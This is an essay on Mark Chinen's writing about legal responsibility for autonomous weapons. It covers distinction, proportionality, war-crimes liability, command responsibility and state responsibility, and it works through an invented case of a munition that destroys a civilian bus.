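# Mark Chinen on autonomous weapons, state responsibility and international humanitarian law

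## Chinen's work and the law that applies to autonomous weapons

Mark Chinen is a professor at Seattle University School of Law who writes on international law and on legal responsibility for machines that act without continuous human control. He joined the school in 1996, after seven years at the law firm Covington & Burling in Washington, and has taught contracts, international trade, public international law and artificial intelligence law. Weapons are a side subject in his work, and no title on his list of publications, which runs to early 2024, mentions them. He discusses them as part of a wider argument about who should be held responsible for harm caused by a machine's decision.

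In *Complexity Theory and the Horizontal and Vertical Dimensions of State Responsibility* (2014), an article for the European Journal of International Law, Chinen asked why citizens should bear the cost when their state breaks international law. The abstract does not mention weapons. The article is indirectly relevant to autonomous weapons because it deals with the gap between a state that owes money and the people who end up paying.

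The main text is Chinen's *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility* (2016), published in the Virginia Journal of Law and Technology. It considers three situations: a self-driving car injures someone, a computer program makes a contract that its owner never authorised, and a weapon that picks its own targets fails to tell civilians from soldiers. Chinen discusses liability for weapons in one paragraph of the article, which is more than fifty pages long, and returns to it briefly later. In that paragraph he mostly reports what other lawyers think, so readers have to distinguish their views from his own.

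He then expanded the article into a book, *Law and Autonomous Machines* (Chinen, 2019). It argues, as the article did, that legal responsibility and autonomous machines shape each other's development. None of its ten chapter titles mentions weapons. *The International Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Chinen, 2023) examines the formal and informal standards that states, companies and other groups are producing for AI, and proposes judging them by international human rights. Its abstract does not mention weapons either.

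### What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on an official definition. This one follows the wording of Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The study omits "lethal", which United Nations documents often add, because whether anyone dies depends on how soldiers use a weapon, not on its design.

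Such a weapon carries a target profile, a stored description of the kind of object it should attack. Its software compares sensor data from the surroundings with the profile, and a match triggers the attack. The human decision to use force therefore comes earlier than it does with a rifle, and it rests on assumptions about what will be in the area when the weapon finds a match. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the people who configure and launch the weapon will not necessarily know exactly what it will hit, or where and when.

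A strike in Ukraine comes close to meeting the definition. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, the drone had an experimental autonomous targeting system, and these were the first civilian deaths from such a system that Ukraine has documented. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, calls the weapon fully autonomous. But the details come from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage, and in their account operators directed the aircraft, even if software handled the targeting.

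Many drones that the press describes as AI-guided fall outside the definition because a human still chooses what to attack. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), an article on a Czech news site, describes Ukrainian tests in which drones from seven makers had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and finish the attack without the pilot. Six makers passed. The operator still decides when to switch on the autonomous mode, and the software then follows the chosen target and completes the attack.

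No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The forum works by consensus, so any one country can block a text. Activists there said that armed forces had in some instances used drones that strike independently, though not yet widely. A forecast Chinen made in a footnote ten years earlier has so far held for weapons. He wrote that legal limits on autonomous machines were unlikely in the near term, because people see large advantages in them and the threat to most individuals is diffuse.

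### The rules on attacks

In the meantime, international humanitarian law applies. It governs conduct in armed conflict and is also known as the law of armed conflict or the law of war. States accepted in 2019 that it continues to apply fully to autonomous weapons. Most of this debate concerns two of its rules.

Distinction requires soldiers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An attack can satisfy one rule and break the other. For example, an army that aims at an ammunition truck respects distinction because the truck is a military objective, but the attack may well be disproportionate if the truck carries only a few crates and stands beside a full apartment block.

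Distinction is partly a matter of recognition, such as whether a machine can tell a troop carrier from a bus. Proportionality requires someone to weigh lives against military gain, which are hard to compare, based on what the attacker expects beforehand. Chinen covers both rules in a single sentence. He describes proportional force as the extent necessary to respond to armed force or to achieve a military objective, which is closer to the separate principle of military necessity than to the comparison lawyers make when they assess an attack. This does little to weaken his argument, which concerns responsibility after the event, but it makes his article a poor source on the law of targeting.

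Lawyers and governments disagree about how much human judgement these rules require. Some hold that humanitarian law regulates effects, so an army may use any mix of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. Others hold that the law also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. Boulanin and colleagues find no general answer in the existing rules, but they conclude that using a weapon would be unlawful if nobody could limit its effects as distinction and proportionality require, and most likely unlawful if nobody could sufficiently foresee those effects. On responsibility, which is Chinen's subject, they add that investigators must be able to trace what the weapon did back to the people involved, because otherwise neither a person nor a state can be held responsible for a violation.

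### Two routes to responsibility

When an attack breaks these rules, international law offers two separate routes.

The first is individual criminal responsibility, under which a person, such as a soldier or commander, can be tried and punished for a war crime, a serious violation of humanitarian law. The prosecutor must prove both what the accused did and the accused's mens rea, the state of mind the crime requires, such as intent or knowledge. Under command responsibility, a superior who took no part in a crime may still be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Because a weapon cannot stand trial, lawyers and philosophers speak of an accountability gap when no person meets the conditions for liability.

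The second route is state responsibility, the rules that decide when a state answers for a breach of international law and what it then owes. The standard statement of these rules is the 2001 draft articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The rules require a breach of an obligation and attribution, which treats the conduct of a person or organ as the conduct of the state. Attribution is needed because a state can act only through people. An army is the clearest example of an organ whose acts count as the state's own.

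Chinen sets out the consequences for a state that breaches an obligation, none of which involves imprisonment. The state must still perform the obligation, stop the wrongful act if it is continuing, and make full reparation. Reparation can include restitution (a return to the situation before the breach), compensation for damage that restitution does not cover, and satisfaction, such as an apology, for injuries that neither can make good.

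Individual criminal responsibility and state responsibility are independent of each other. A court can convict a soldier even if nobody has brought a claim against the state, and a state may owe compensation for an attack even if no soldier is tried. War crimes trials examine soldiers and commanders one at a time, while the law of state responsibility treats the state as a single unit and pays little attention to its parts. Chinen sees this as a weakness when machines are involved, because neither body of law developed around large systems in which people and machines make decisions together.

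### Chinen's two parameters

In the 2016 article, Chinen sorts cases along two parameters. One is the nexus between machine and human activity, meaning how closely a machine's act is tied to what some person wanted, ordered or did. Lawyers try to keep that tie as tight as they can, and Chinen lists the doctrines they use to do so. The civil doctrines include product liability and agency, the law under which one person answers for what another does on his behalf. The criminal ones are aiding and abetting, conspiracy, joint criminal enterprise (liability for taking part in a common criminal plan) and command responsibility. The tie is obvious when the machine is a simple tool, so nobody discusses the role of the pruning shears when a man uses them to damage his neighbour's bushes.

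The other parameter is how much the machine decides for itself. Chinen draws an analogy from agency law. An employer is normally liable for accidents that a driver causes on the job, but may not be if the driver has gone off on an errand of his own, which common-law lawyers call a frolic and detour. A sufficiently autonomous machine could do something comparable, and its act would then no longer look like the act of the person who sent it out.

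This can happen even when a machine has nothing like free will. Chinen quotes the ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write that hundreds of people and several companies contribute parts to a modern computer. They write that there may be no single person or group who can fully grasp how the finished system will respond to new inputs. If a designer could not foresee what the system would do, it is hard to call the result the designer's doing.

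However, a high degree of autonomy does not by itself remove human responsibility. Chinen says that assigning liability to people seems relatively straightforward when they design a completely autonomous machine for a particular end and use it for that end. This matters for weapons because armies buy and launch them for a purpose. Liability is harder to assign when the purpose is clear but the particular act was not part of it.

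The 2026 drones show that the two parameters can vary separately, though Chinen does not apply them to these drones himself. In the Ukrainian tests, the human tie is close and the machine decides little, since a pilot has already picked the vehicle. The Molniya drone is also launched with a clear human purpose, but software appears to make more of the decision about what to hit. A soldier sent each drone to attack something, but the soldier clearly chose the target only in the Ukrainian tests.

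### Responsibility by association

Chinen argues that as machines make more decisions, it becomes harder to defend blaming a person for what the machines do. The blame starts to rest on the person's link to the machine (having owned it, built it or commanded the unit that used it) rather than on personal fault. Chinen uses the term "associational responsibility" for holding someone responsible because of a link to the wrongdoer.

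Judges and legislators sometimes accept liability by association. Under strict liability, for example, a court can order a company to pay for damage without proof of carelessness. But Chinen thinks lawyers are generally uneasy with it, and that their unease matches ordinary moral views. Most people would not punish a woman for her brother's crime. The philosopher Gary Watson, on whom Chinen draws, holds that sanctions are unfair unless the person had a reasonable opportunity to avoid them.

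Another objection is practical, because a person who expects to be held liable for someone else's wrong whatever she does has less reason to take care. This is the weaker of the two objections, and Chinen gives part of the answer in a footnote, where he says that strict liability tends to reduce dangerous activity because it makes dangerous products more expensive. He does not extend this reasoning to war, but by the same reasoning a commander who expected to be held responsible for every error of a weapon might decide not to use it.

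Philosophers who write on group responsibility have looked for a condition that would make blame by association fair, and Chinen tests two of their proposals. One is a shared goal. Members of a conspiracy all want the crime to happen, so it seems right that each should answer for it. But soldiers in a unit also share a mission, and the law does not impute one soldier's war crime to the rest. Engineers who build an autonomous machine share a goal too, but unlike the conspirators' goal, it is usually respectable.

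The other proposed justification is shared benefit, the idea that whoever gains from an activity should answer for the harm it causes. Chinen relies on the legal philosopher Mark Reiff, who objects that members of a group do not benefit equally, and that receiving a benefit is a different wrong from the one that caused the harm. Chinen concludes that no single justification is completely satisfactory. But he dislikes holding nobody responsible just as much, because designers and officers would then have little incentive to keep a weapon within the law of war.

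His concept of responsibility by association is broad. It would apply both to a manufacturer who pays damages without being at fault and to an officer whom a court convicts for a machine's error, although damages and a prison sentence are very different burdens. That difference cannot be ignored for weapons, because one route to responsibility leads to punishment and the other mainly to reparation.

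### The case of the bus

The following case is invented. During a war between two states, an artillery battalion launches an autonomous munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until its software finds a match for its target profile and then dives at it. The battalion commander approves the launch and sets the search area, a twelve-kilometre stretch of road behind enemy lines. After the launch, nobody selects or confirms a target, and nobody can call the munition back. Forty minutes later, it destroys a civilian bus and kills nineteen passengers. No soldiers or military equipment are on the bus or near it. The munition belongs to the army, and a private company designed and built it.

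The case has three versions, which differ in what the commander wanted and what people knew.

- **(a) The ordered attack.** The commander ordered an attack on civilians. The crew loaded a profile that matches buses, on the commander's instructions, and the commander picked this road because buses use it.
- **(b) The known defect.** The profile describes armoured troop carriers, and the commander wanted to hit troop carriers. Test reports on the commander's desk showed that the system often misidentified buses as troop carriers. The commander had read them, knew that buses were running on the road that day, and approved the launch.
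- **(c) The unforeseeable error.** The profile again describes armoured troop carriers. The munition had passed its legal review and a long series of trials, including trials with buses, without a mistake of this kind. The commander had checked the road and had no reason to doubt the system. Engineers who later study the recorded data find that a rare combination of low sun, dust and a damaged roof rack produced the match, and they agree that nobody could have foreseen it.

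## Whether a person can be convicted for what an autonomous weapon does

The idea that a weapon might commit an atrocity for which nobody is to blame is familiar from moral philosophy. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine acts for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers, and not because of a malfunction or confusion about orders. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when a machine does it.

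Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held morally and legally responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, he writes, and their relatives have a right to know who killed them and why. He also gives the practical reason that a war crime can't be prosecuted if nobody can identify the person behind it, which he expects would have a disastrous effect on how armies fight.

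The programmer is at fault if the design was careless. But if the manufacturer warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

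Sparrow thinks that once a machine really chooses its own targets, punishing the commander would mean punishing an officer for decisions the officer did not control, because the commander's orders influence what the machine does but do not determine it. He therefore rejects the comparison with long-range artillery, which makes the commander look like a better candidate for punishment. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and armies hold that officer responsible for the decision to fire. Punishing the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer, and Sparrow does not believe machines ever will in the sense required.

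Sparrow likens the problem to the use of child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army that held the commander responsible for everything the weapon does would wrong its own officer, but if it didn't, it would wrong the people the weapon kills. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than its title suggests. He uses "autonomy" to mean that a machine forms and revises its own beliefs and acts on its own reasons. He says that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, and he counts the systems of 2007 among them. One of his examples is an American munition meant to search an area of 33 square miles, identify targets such as missile launchers and attack them. The munition in the bus case works in much the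 same way. On Sparrow's account, therefore, the artillery comparison seems to hold for it, and the commander remains morally responsible for the decision to launch, although a conviction requires more than moral responsibility.

### The legal version of the argument

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) made accountability part of the case for banning these weapons. *Losing Humanity report*, a summary by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, explains that obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, made the argument in detail.

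An autonomous weapon cannot itself be convicted, because it has no intentions and international courts can try only natural persons. Commanders and operators would be directly liable only in rare circumstances, when a prosecutor could show that they meant to commit crimes by misusing the weapon and were able to do so. Programmers and manufacturers would usually not intend the unlawful attack and might not even foresee it. Human Rights Watch also thinks that command responsibility fails as a basis for conviction, for reasons examined below using the bus case.

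Lawsuits would not make up for the lack of criminal trials. In the United States, the military is immune from claims about combat in wartime and about acts committed abroad, and contractors that build a weapon to government specifications generally share this immunity. Human Rights Watch rejects no-fault compensation as a substitute because such a scheme would pay victims without condemning or deterring anyone.

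Chinen cites several writers who disagree, including Christopher Toscano, who argued in 2015 that the existing law of command responsibility is enough. Toscano expects autonomous weapons to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because they can stay objective, act more cautiously and exceed human biological limits. The weapons also constantly record data that investigators could use after an incident.

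However, Toscano's confidence in existing law rests partly on the assumption that people will stay in the loop in the near term, which excludes the weapons at issue here. Sparrow had already predicted that human approval would not last, because combat would become too fast for it and enemies would attack the communication links.

The point about records is stronger. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) agree that digital logs could help investigators trace a violation to particular people, but warn that it may be impossible to see how the software reached its decision. A log could easily show which target profile the crew loaded, but it might not show why the software matched a bus to that profile.

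Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whose article Chinen also cites, object to arguments like Sparrow's on different grounds. They suggest that such arguments appeal mainly to people who trust individual criminal liability to enforce the laws of war. Other mechanisms can encourage compliance, they say, and the threat of prosecution could discourage the development of systems that might reduce harm to civilians. This is a good reason not to convict blameless officers, but it applies poorly to officers who ignore a known defect, because fear of prosecution would then mostly prevent launches that nobody should make.

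### Chinen's answer to Sparrow

Chinen agrees with the critics that an officer who instructs a machine to commit a war crime would obviously be liable for it. For other cases, he reports several commentators' view that an officer in the field, let alone the commanding officer, may lack the necessary mens rea, and adds that this depends on the circumstances. He does not distinguish between knowledge, recklessness and negligence, although the outcome of most trials would depend on those distinctions.

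Chinen's reply to Sparrow, whom he misnames Peter on page 361, is more original. He writes that even if Sparrow is right about the ethics, the weapon is not necessarily illegal. Where the law permits whatever it does not expressly prohibit, an army may use a machine even if no programmer or officer would be liable for what it does.

Chinen shows that the lack of a defendant does not by itself make a weapon illegal, but the point is narrow. The law of war has its own prohibitions, which may apply whether or not anyone can be put on trial. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that a weapon whose targeting is highly unpredictable could be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful.

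He thinks this makes the problem worse. Armies can keep using a weapon even though nobody is held responsible for its errors, civilians suffer the harm, and the incentive to obey the law weakens.

Chinen considers whether a new idea of responsibility could close the gap. F. Allan Hanson, for example, proposes that when a person can do something only with the help of a machine, responsibility belongs to the two together. Chinen answers that only the person would feel the sanction, and that the person might reasonably think it unfair if the harm was unforeseeable. He expects beliefs about individual responsibility to change only slightly, and concludes on page 378 that the gap is likely to persist.

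### What the commander knew

The bus case shows that the size of the gap depends on details of criminal law. Gaeta argues that whoever employs the weapon performs the attack, even if software selects the target or fails, just as when a conventional weapon malfunctions. She therefore rejects the possible defence that the munition, not the commander, attacked the bus. Conviction would then depend on the commander's state of mind.

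Two treaties define the crime of attacking civilians differently. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, covers "wilfully" attacking civilians when the attack causes death or serious injury. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally" directing an attack at civilians, whether or not anyone dies.

The ordered attack in version (a) meets both definitions. Bo and colleagues say it is undisputed that deliberately programming and launching an autonomous weapon against civilians satisfies the mental element in each treaty. The prosecutor would also have good evidence, since the crew loaded a profile that matches buses. Crew members who knew its purpose could be liable for taking part.

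Version (b), the known defect, is much harder. The commander did not want to hit a bus, and test reports of frequent errors fall short of the practical certainty that lawyers treat as a form of intent. A prosecutor could more plausibly prove recklessness, meaning that the commander foresaw the risk to civilians and took it without justification. Many European legal systems have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, which covers someone who foresees a likely result and accepts it.

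Under Additional Protocol I, recklessness is probably enough. Bo and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross reads "wilfully" to include recklessness and that international tribunals have agreed, although the reading remains contested. Gaeta finds support for it in the Galić judgment of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. As she reads the judgment, the accused must intend the attack but need only be reckless about whether the people attacked are civilians. The commander in version (b) intended the launch and knew about both the defect and the buses.

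The International Criminal Court would probably acquit the commander. The Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge, and many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness. Gaeta adds that the court's own definitions of the crimes require intent to target civilians as well as intent to attack. Scholars still dispute whether "intentionally" could include *dolus eventualis*. A charge of launching a disproportionate attack would probably fail too, because the prosecutor would have to prove the commander knew that the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm, and the test reports showed only a risk of it.

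The same launch could therefore lead to a conviction in one court and an acquittal in another. National laws also differ. According to Bo and colleagues, some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others may treat careless use of a weapon as a disciplinary matter. The dispute over recklessness is older than autonomous weapons, and states could settle it without a new theory of responsibility. If all states accepted recklessness as enough for a conviction, convictions would be possible well beyond the rare cases of deliberate misuse that Human Rights Watch describes.

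A court would also have to decide how much a commander should know about the weapon. Bo and colleagues think that users may assume that the people who developed and tested it acted in good faith, because no single person in an army can know everything. In version (b) the commander has read the test reports and loses that excuse. If the reports had never left the procurement office, the testers would have known about the defect and the commander about the buses, but perhaps nobody about both. Everyone might then escape conviction, even though the army as a whole had the information it needed. At least with present weapons, divided knowledge of this kind seems a more likely source of accountability gaps than a machine that acts for reasons of its own.

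The company's engineers would be harder to convict than the commander. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and Gaeta argues that programmers in principle cannot be responsible for a war crime when the system fails, because they usually work in peacetime and with no particular conflict in view. Bo and colleagues are more open to charging developers with aiding and abetting, since assistance can be remote in time and place from the crime. But the Rome Statute requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and an engineer who supplied a flawed munition hoping it would hit troop carriers had no such purpose.

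### When the subordinate is a machine

Command responsibility attracts prosecutors because it requires less proof about the commander's state of mind. Carelessness can be enough, because under the Rome Statute a court can convict a military commander who should have known that forces under his control were committing crimes, or were about to, and who failed to take reasonable measures.

Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can count as one of those forces. Bo and colleagues report that some think a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon resembles the one with a soldier. Others reply that the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no criminal intent or knowledge. Human Rights Watch takes this second view and adds that, even if courts overlooked the problem, commanders would often be unable to predict the unlawful act or stop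 it in time. It also argues that punishing the weapon afterwards would make no sense.

The objection is sound. States at the Geneva talks have agreed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines and that nobody should anthropomorphise these weapons. Both principles are hard to reconcile with treating a munition as a soldier who breaks the law.

The doctrine would add little to the bus case anyway. A commander must have effective control over the subordinate, and some scholars whom Bo and colleagues cite think that effective control over a weapon requires constant monitoring and the ability to abort. Nobody can call this munition back, so the commander could have prevented the attack only by refusing to launch. Approving the launch was the commander's own act, which the rules on direct liability already cover.

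If the munition had carried a camera and an abort switch, a prosecutor could ask why the operator did not stop it from diving at a bus. Even then, the charge would be uncertain. Bo and colleagues find it unsettled whether failing to stop an attack amounts to committing the war crime, and the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

Command responsibility still applies when the subordinate is human. If the brigade commander learned of the order in version (a) and did nothing, a court could convict the commander for failing to punish a subordinate's crime. In version (b), the same charge would depend on whether recklessness had made the launch a crime. Toscano is therefore right that the doctrine covers some attacks with autonomous weapons, but it cannot support a conviction where no human has committed a crime.

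### The unforeseeable error

Nobody in version (c) is guilty under either treaty. As Bo and colleagues explain, a person cannot have the required intent or knowledge about an effect that nobody could foresee. A negligence charge would also fail, because the commander checked the road and relied on a weapon that had passed its legal review and trials.

One way to decide whether this is a gap or an accident is to imagine a person in the machine's place. If a human gunner had looked at the same bus through the same dust and reasonably taken it for a troop carrier, a court would have no ground to convict the gunner, so using software has not let a guilty person escape. Version (c) is therefore an accident, and nobody should go to prison for it. Sparrow's surrendering soldiers are different, because a human pilot who bombed them would be guilty. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and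 that sometimes nobody can justly answer for a death, but he objects to weapons that typically produce such cases.

Those who see a gap can reasonably reply with the theory of normal accidents, which Bo and colleagues cite. It holds that failures are inevitable over time in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Perhaps nobody can foresee a particular failure, but an army that launches thousands of munitions can foresee that some will fail. A trial about one launch may never examine the earlier decision to accept a certain rate of failure. Artillery has an error rate too, but software makes the problem worse because the same mistake could recur across a fleet. Gaeta, drawing on work by Paul Scharre, notes that a flaw in one system is likely to exist in every identical system.

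The commander's excuse also no longer holds once engineers have reported that low sun, dust and a damaged roof rack can produce a false match. An officer who ignores the report and launches in similar conditions is much closer to version (b). Bo and colleagues therefore urge states to work out which accidents people should be able to foresee from testing and training.

Version (c) may still involve an accountability gap. Gaeta holds that an attack on civilians violates humanitarian law even if it results from an honest and reasonable mistake, while other lawyers think the targeting rules implicitly allow for such mistakes. If she is right, nineteen people died in an unlawful attack and no court can convict anyone for it. Chinen would then be correct that the gap persists, but criminal law could close it only by punishing someone who had done nothing wrong. The passengers' families would have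 to seek any remedy elsewhere, most obviously from the state whose army launched the munition.

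## Whether state responsibility fills the gap, and who pays

A state can owe compensation even when no officer can be convicted, so some lawyers think the lack of a defendant matters less than Sparrow supposes. Chinen reports the argument briefly in the 2016 article, citing the international lawyer Marco Sassòli. On this argument, the army deploys the weapon as part of a state function, so the weapon's actions count as the state's. Chinen compares this with proposals to make manufacturers of self-driving cars strictly liable.

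Chinen also suggests that holding a state responsible for a robot weapon would not be a big step, because the weapon would be state property. (A stray double negative on page 366 reverses the sentence's meaning, but the context makes his view clear.) But ownership is not the legal test. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that international law has no general rule making states responsible for their objects, only special regimes for objects such as spacecraft. A state is usually held responsible through the people who use the weapon.

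### Whose act the attack is

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. Attribution is straightforward in every version of the bus case. The battalion commander belongs to the armed forces, which are an organ of the state under Article 4. Article 7 extends attribution to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so the government could not escape responsibility for the ordered attack in version (a) by showing that the commander had ignored its orders. Gaeta adds that under Additional Protocol I a state at war answers for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Some commentators think this includes acts soldiers commit in a private capacity.

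Lawyers disagree more about the reasoning than about the result. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from the principle that a state acts only through human beings and asks what human conduct remains when software carries out most of the operation. She answers that the relevant conduct moves up the chain of command. An operator with a few seconds to press an abort button has little influence over what a weapon does, while the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits have a great deal. In the bus case, the relevant conduct is that of the commander who approved the launch and chose the stretch of road.

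Boutin sees a problem only with future systems so independent that their link to any human is too weak to make the state responsible. She suggests that such a system could count as an agent acting under the state's direction or control, but worries that this would support treating machines as legal persons. Gaeta finds the distinction unconvincing because she sees no reason why the decision to deploy should be a sufficient link for today's weapons but not for more advanced ones. In her view, an attack by the armed forces is the state's act whatever weapon they use.

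Pacholska also proposes changing the law to treat fully autonomous weapons as state agents. She thinks it would be unfair for a commander to face military justice because a complex weapon malfunctioned after passing its legal review. But attributing a launch to the state does not convict the commander, and Gaeta's simpler account is enough for the bus case.

State responsibility also helps when knowledge is divided. In version (b), the known defect, the test reports might never have left the procurement office, but that office and the battalion are organs of the same state. Boutin argues that a state's duties begin while it is developing or buying a weapon, and include testing what it buys from private companies. Failing to test the munition properly, or to act on the results, could therefore be a breach in its own right.

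### Whether an honest error is a breach

The comparison with strict liability is only partly right. The 2001 articles add no general requirement of fault, so a claimant must prove intent or carelessness only if the rule the state broke requires it. But Boutin notes that damage without a violation of international law does not make a state responsible, and that strict liability for military AI would require new rules.

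This makes little difference in versions (a) and (b). The commander in (a) deliberately attacked civilians. In (b), the commander knew about the defect and the buses but launched without taking feasible precautions to protect the passengers. An acquittal at the International Criminal Court would not protect the state from a claim.

State responsibility is most needed, but also least certain, in version (c), the unforeseeable error. Gaeta thinks an honest and reasonable mistake can still violate the rule of distinction. Pacholska disagrees, arguing that directing an attack at civilians implies some degree of intent, so a commander who took every feasible precaution and still made a reasonable mistake has not broken the rule.

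Pacholska draws on a 2005 decision of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, a tribunal that ruled on violations in the war between those countries. The Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had probably destroyed civilian property but found no evidence that Eritrea intended to target civilians or acted unlawfully in other ways. She also cites a 2017 English judgment on arms exports to Saudi Arabia and official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. She calls the support modest. The English court was mainly concerned with a different question. The Claims Commission also treated indiscriminate attacks as unlawful, so its decision does not make intent necessary in every case.

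The wording of Additional Protocol I supports Gaeta's view, because it uses "wilfully" when it defines the crime of attacking civilians but not when it sets out the basic prohibition. Payments to victims do not show whether an attack was lawful, because armies often pay without admitting liability. The United States did so after its 2015 air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which many consider an obvious violation.

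Even on Pacholska's view, the state might lose in version (c). She imagines an automated gun guarding a military base at night. Villagers approach, fleeing an attack and carrying machetes for protection, and the system identifies them as a threat. If the commander asks human sentries to check and they wrongly confirm the threat, she finds no breach, provided nothing more could have been done. She blames the resulting gap on humanitarian law, since the commander could have made the same mistake without any AI. But if the gun fires without anyone checking, she finds a breach, because the army had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

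Nobody confirmed that the bus was a troop carrier either. The commander had checked the road before the launch, so the case would depend on whether the army could feasibly have done more, such as keeping a surveillance drone overhead or using a munition that requires confirmation before striking. Pacholska does not discuss such a case, but her reasoning gives the families a plausible claim even if honest mistakes are lawful.

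The state might plead *force majeure*, an excuse for events beyond its control. Pacholska says this usually covers a simple mechanical malfunction, which she distinguishes from a failure of design. Gaeta doubts that an autonomous weapon's error would easily meet the conditions. Governments also have a reason to call errors technical. Pacholska cites United Nations experts who criticised the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen for repeatedly blaming "technical error" for civilian losses without apparent changes to its procedures.

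### What the state would owe

If there was a breach, the state would have to stop any continuing violation and, where appropriate, guarantee that it would not happen again. In the bus case, that could reasonably mean withdrawing the munition until engineers had corrected the fault. Nothing can bring back the nineteen passengers, so reparation would mainly be compensation and perhaps an apology.

Causation could matter at this stage. In the 2014 article, Chinen notes that the International Court of Justice found Serbia responsible for failing to prevent genocide at Srebrenica but awarded Bosnia no compensation. The court could not establish that action by Serbia would have prevented the genocide, so it gave satisfaction in the form of a declaration. The army in version (c) might similarly argue that another check of the road would not have saved the bus. That argument would be hard to believe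 if a drone camera could have shown the bus in plain view.

Someone also has to bring the claim. Zigane explains in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that the injured state can invoke responsibility under Article 42. Article 48 allows other states to invoke it too, because the basic rules of humanitarian law protect interests that all states share. Those states may also take lawful measures under Article 54 to end the violation, which Zigane thinks could include suspending arms transfers. She writes that governments are reluctant in practice to impose such restrictions because of alliances and the arms trade. The families' prospects under these articles would therefore depend heavily on whether a government was willing to act for them.

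### Why Chinen finds the answer incomplete

Chinen accepts that a state can properly bear responsibility, but in the 2014 article he asks why its citizens should bear the cost if the state pays. They may pay directly through higher taxes or indirectly through reduced public services.

His largest example is the $52 billion that a United Nations commission awarded for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The money came from Iraqi oil sales, and critics complained that this punished Iraqis who had no control over the decision to invade.

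His other main example is Paraguay. In 2010 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found it responsible for 13 deaths in the Xákmok Kásek indigenous community and for failing to provide members with adequate water, food, health care and education. In 2012 an arbitral tribunal ordered Paraguay to pay an investor $39 million, plus interest and half the costs of the arbitration. Paraguay does not appear to have argued in either case that it could not afford to meet both obligations, and Chinen concedes that money saved on reparations would not all go to human rights. The example illustrates how the two obligations could compete, but it is not evidence that the award deprived the community of anything.

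Chinen uses complexity theory to explain why the cost is hard to pass on. The theory deals with systems whose many interacting parts produce patterns that nobody would predict from the parts alone. Birds that follow simple rules, such as keeping up and avoiding collisions, can form a V though no bird is programmed to make one. Chinen calls such a pattern emergent and thinks a state is emergent too. It arises from the interactions of people, groups, laws and institutions, persists when individuals leave, and can do things its citizens could not do separately.

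If so, international law is right to treat the state as an actor in its own right. But the same theory weakens the link between the state's act and any individual citizen. A citizen's behaviour may be harmless, and even her approval of a policy may have no meaningful connection with what the state does. Chinen therefore thinks that any rule that passes liability down to people who took no part in the wrong will be partly arbitrary.

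The only weapons in the 2014 article are biological ones, in an example Chinen borrows from David Bella. Bella described scientists at a government organisation following ordinary working rules and incentives that together led to the production of biological weapons. The example resembles the version of the bus case in which several offices each do a small part of the work and nobody sees the whole danger.

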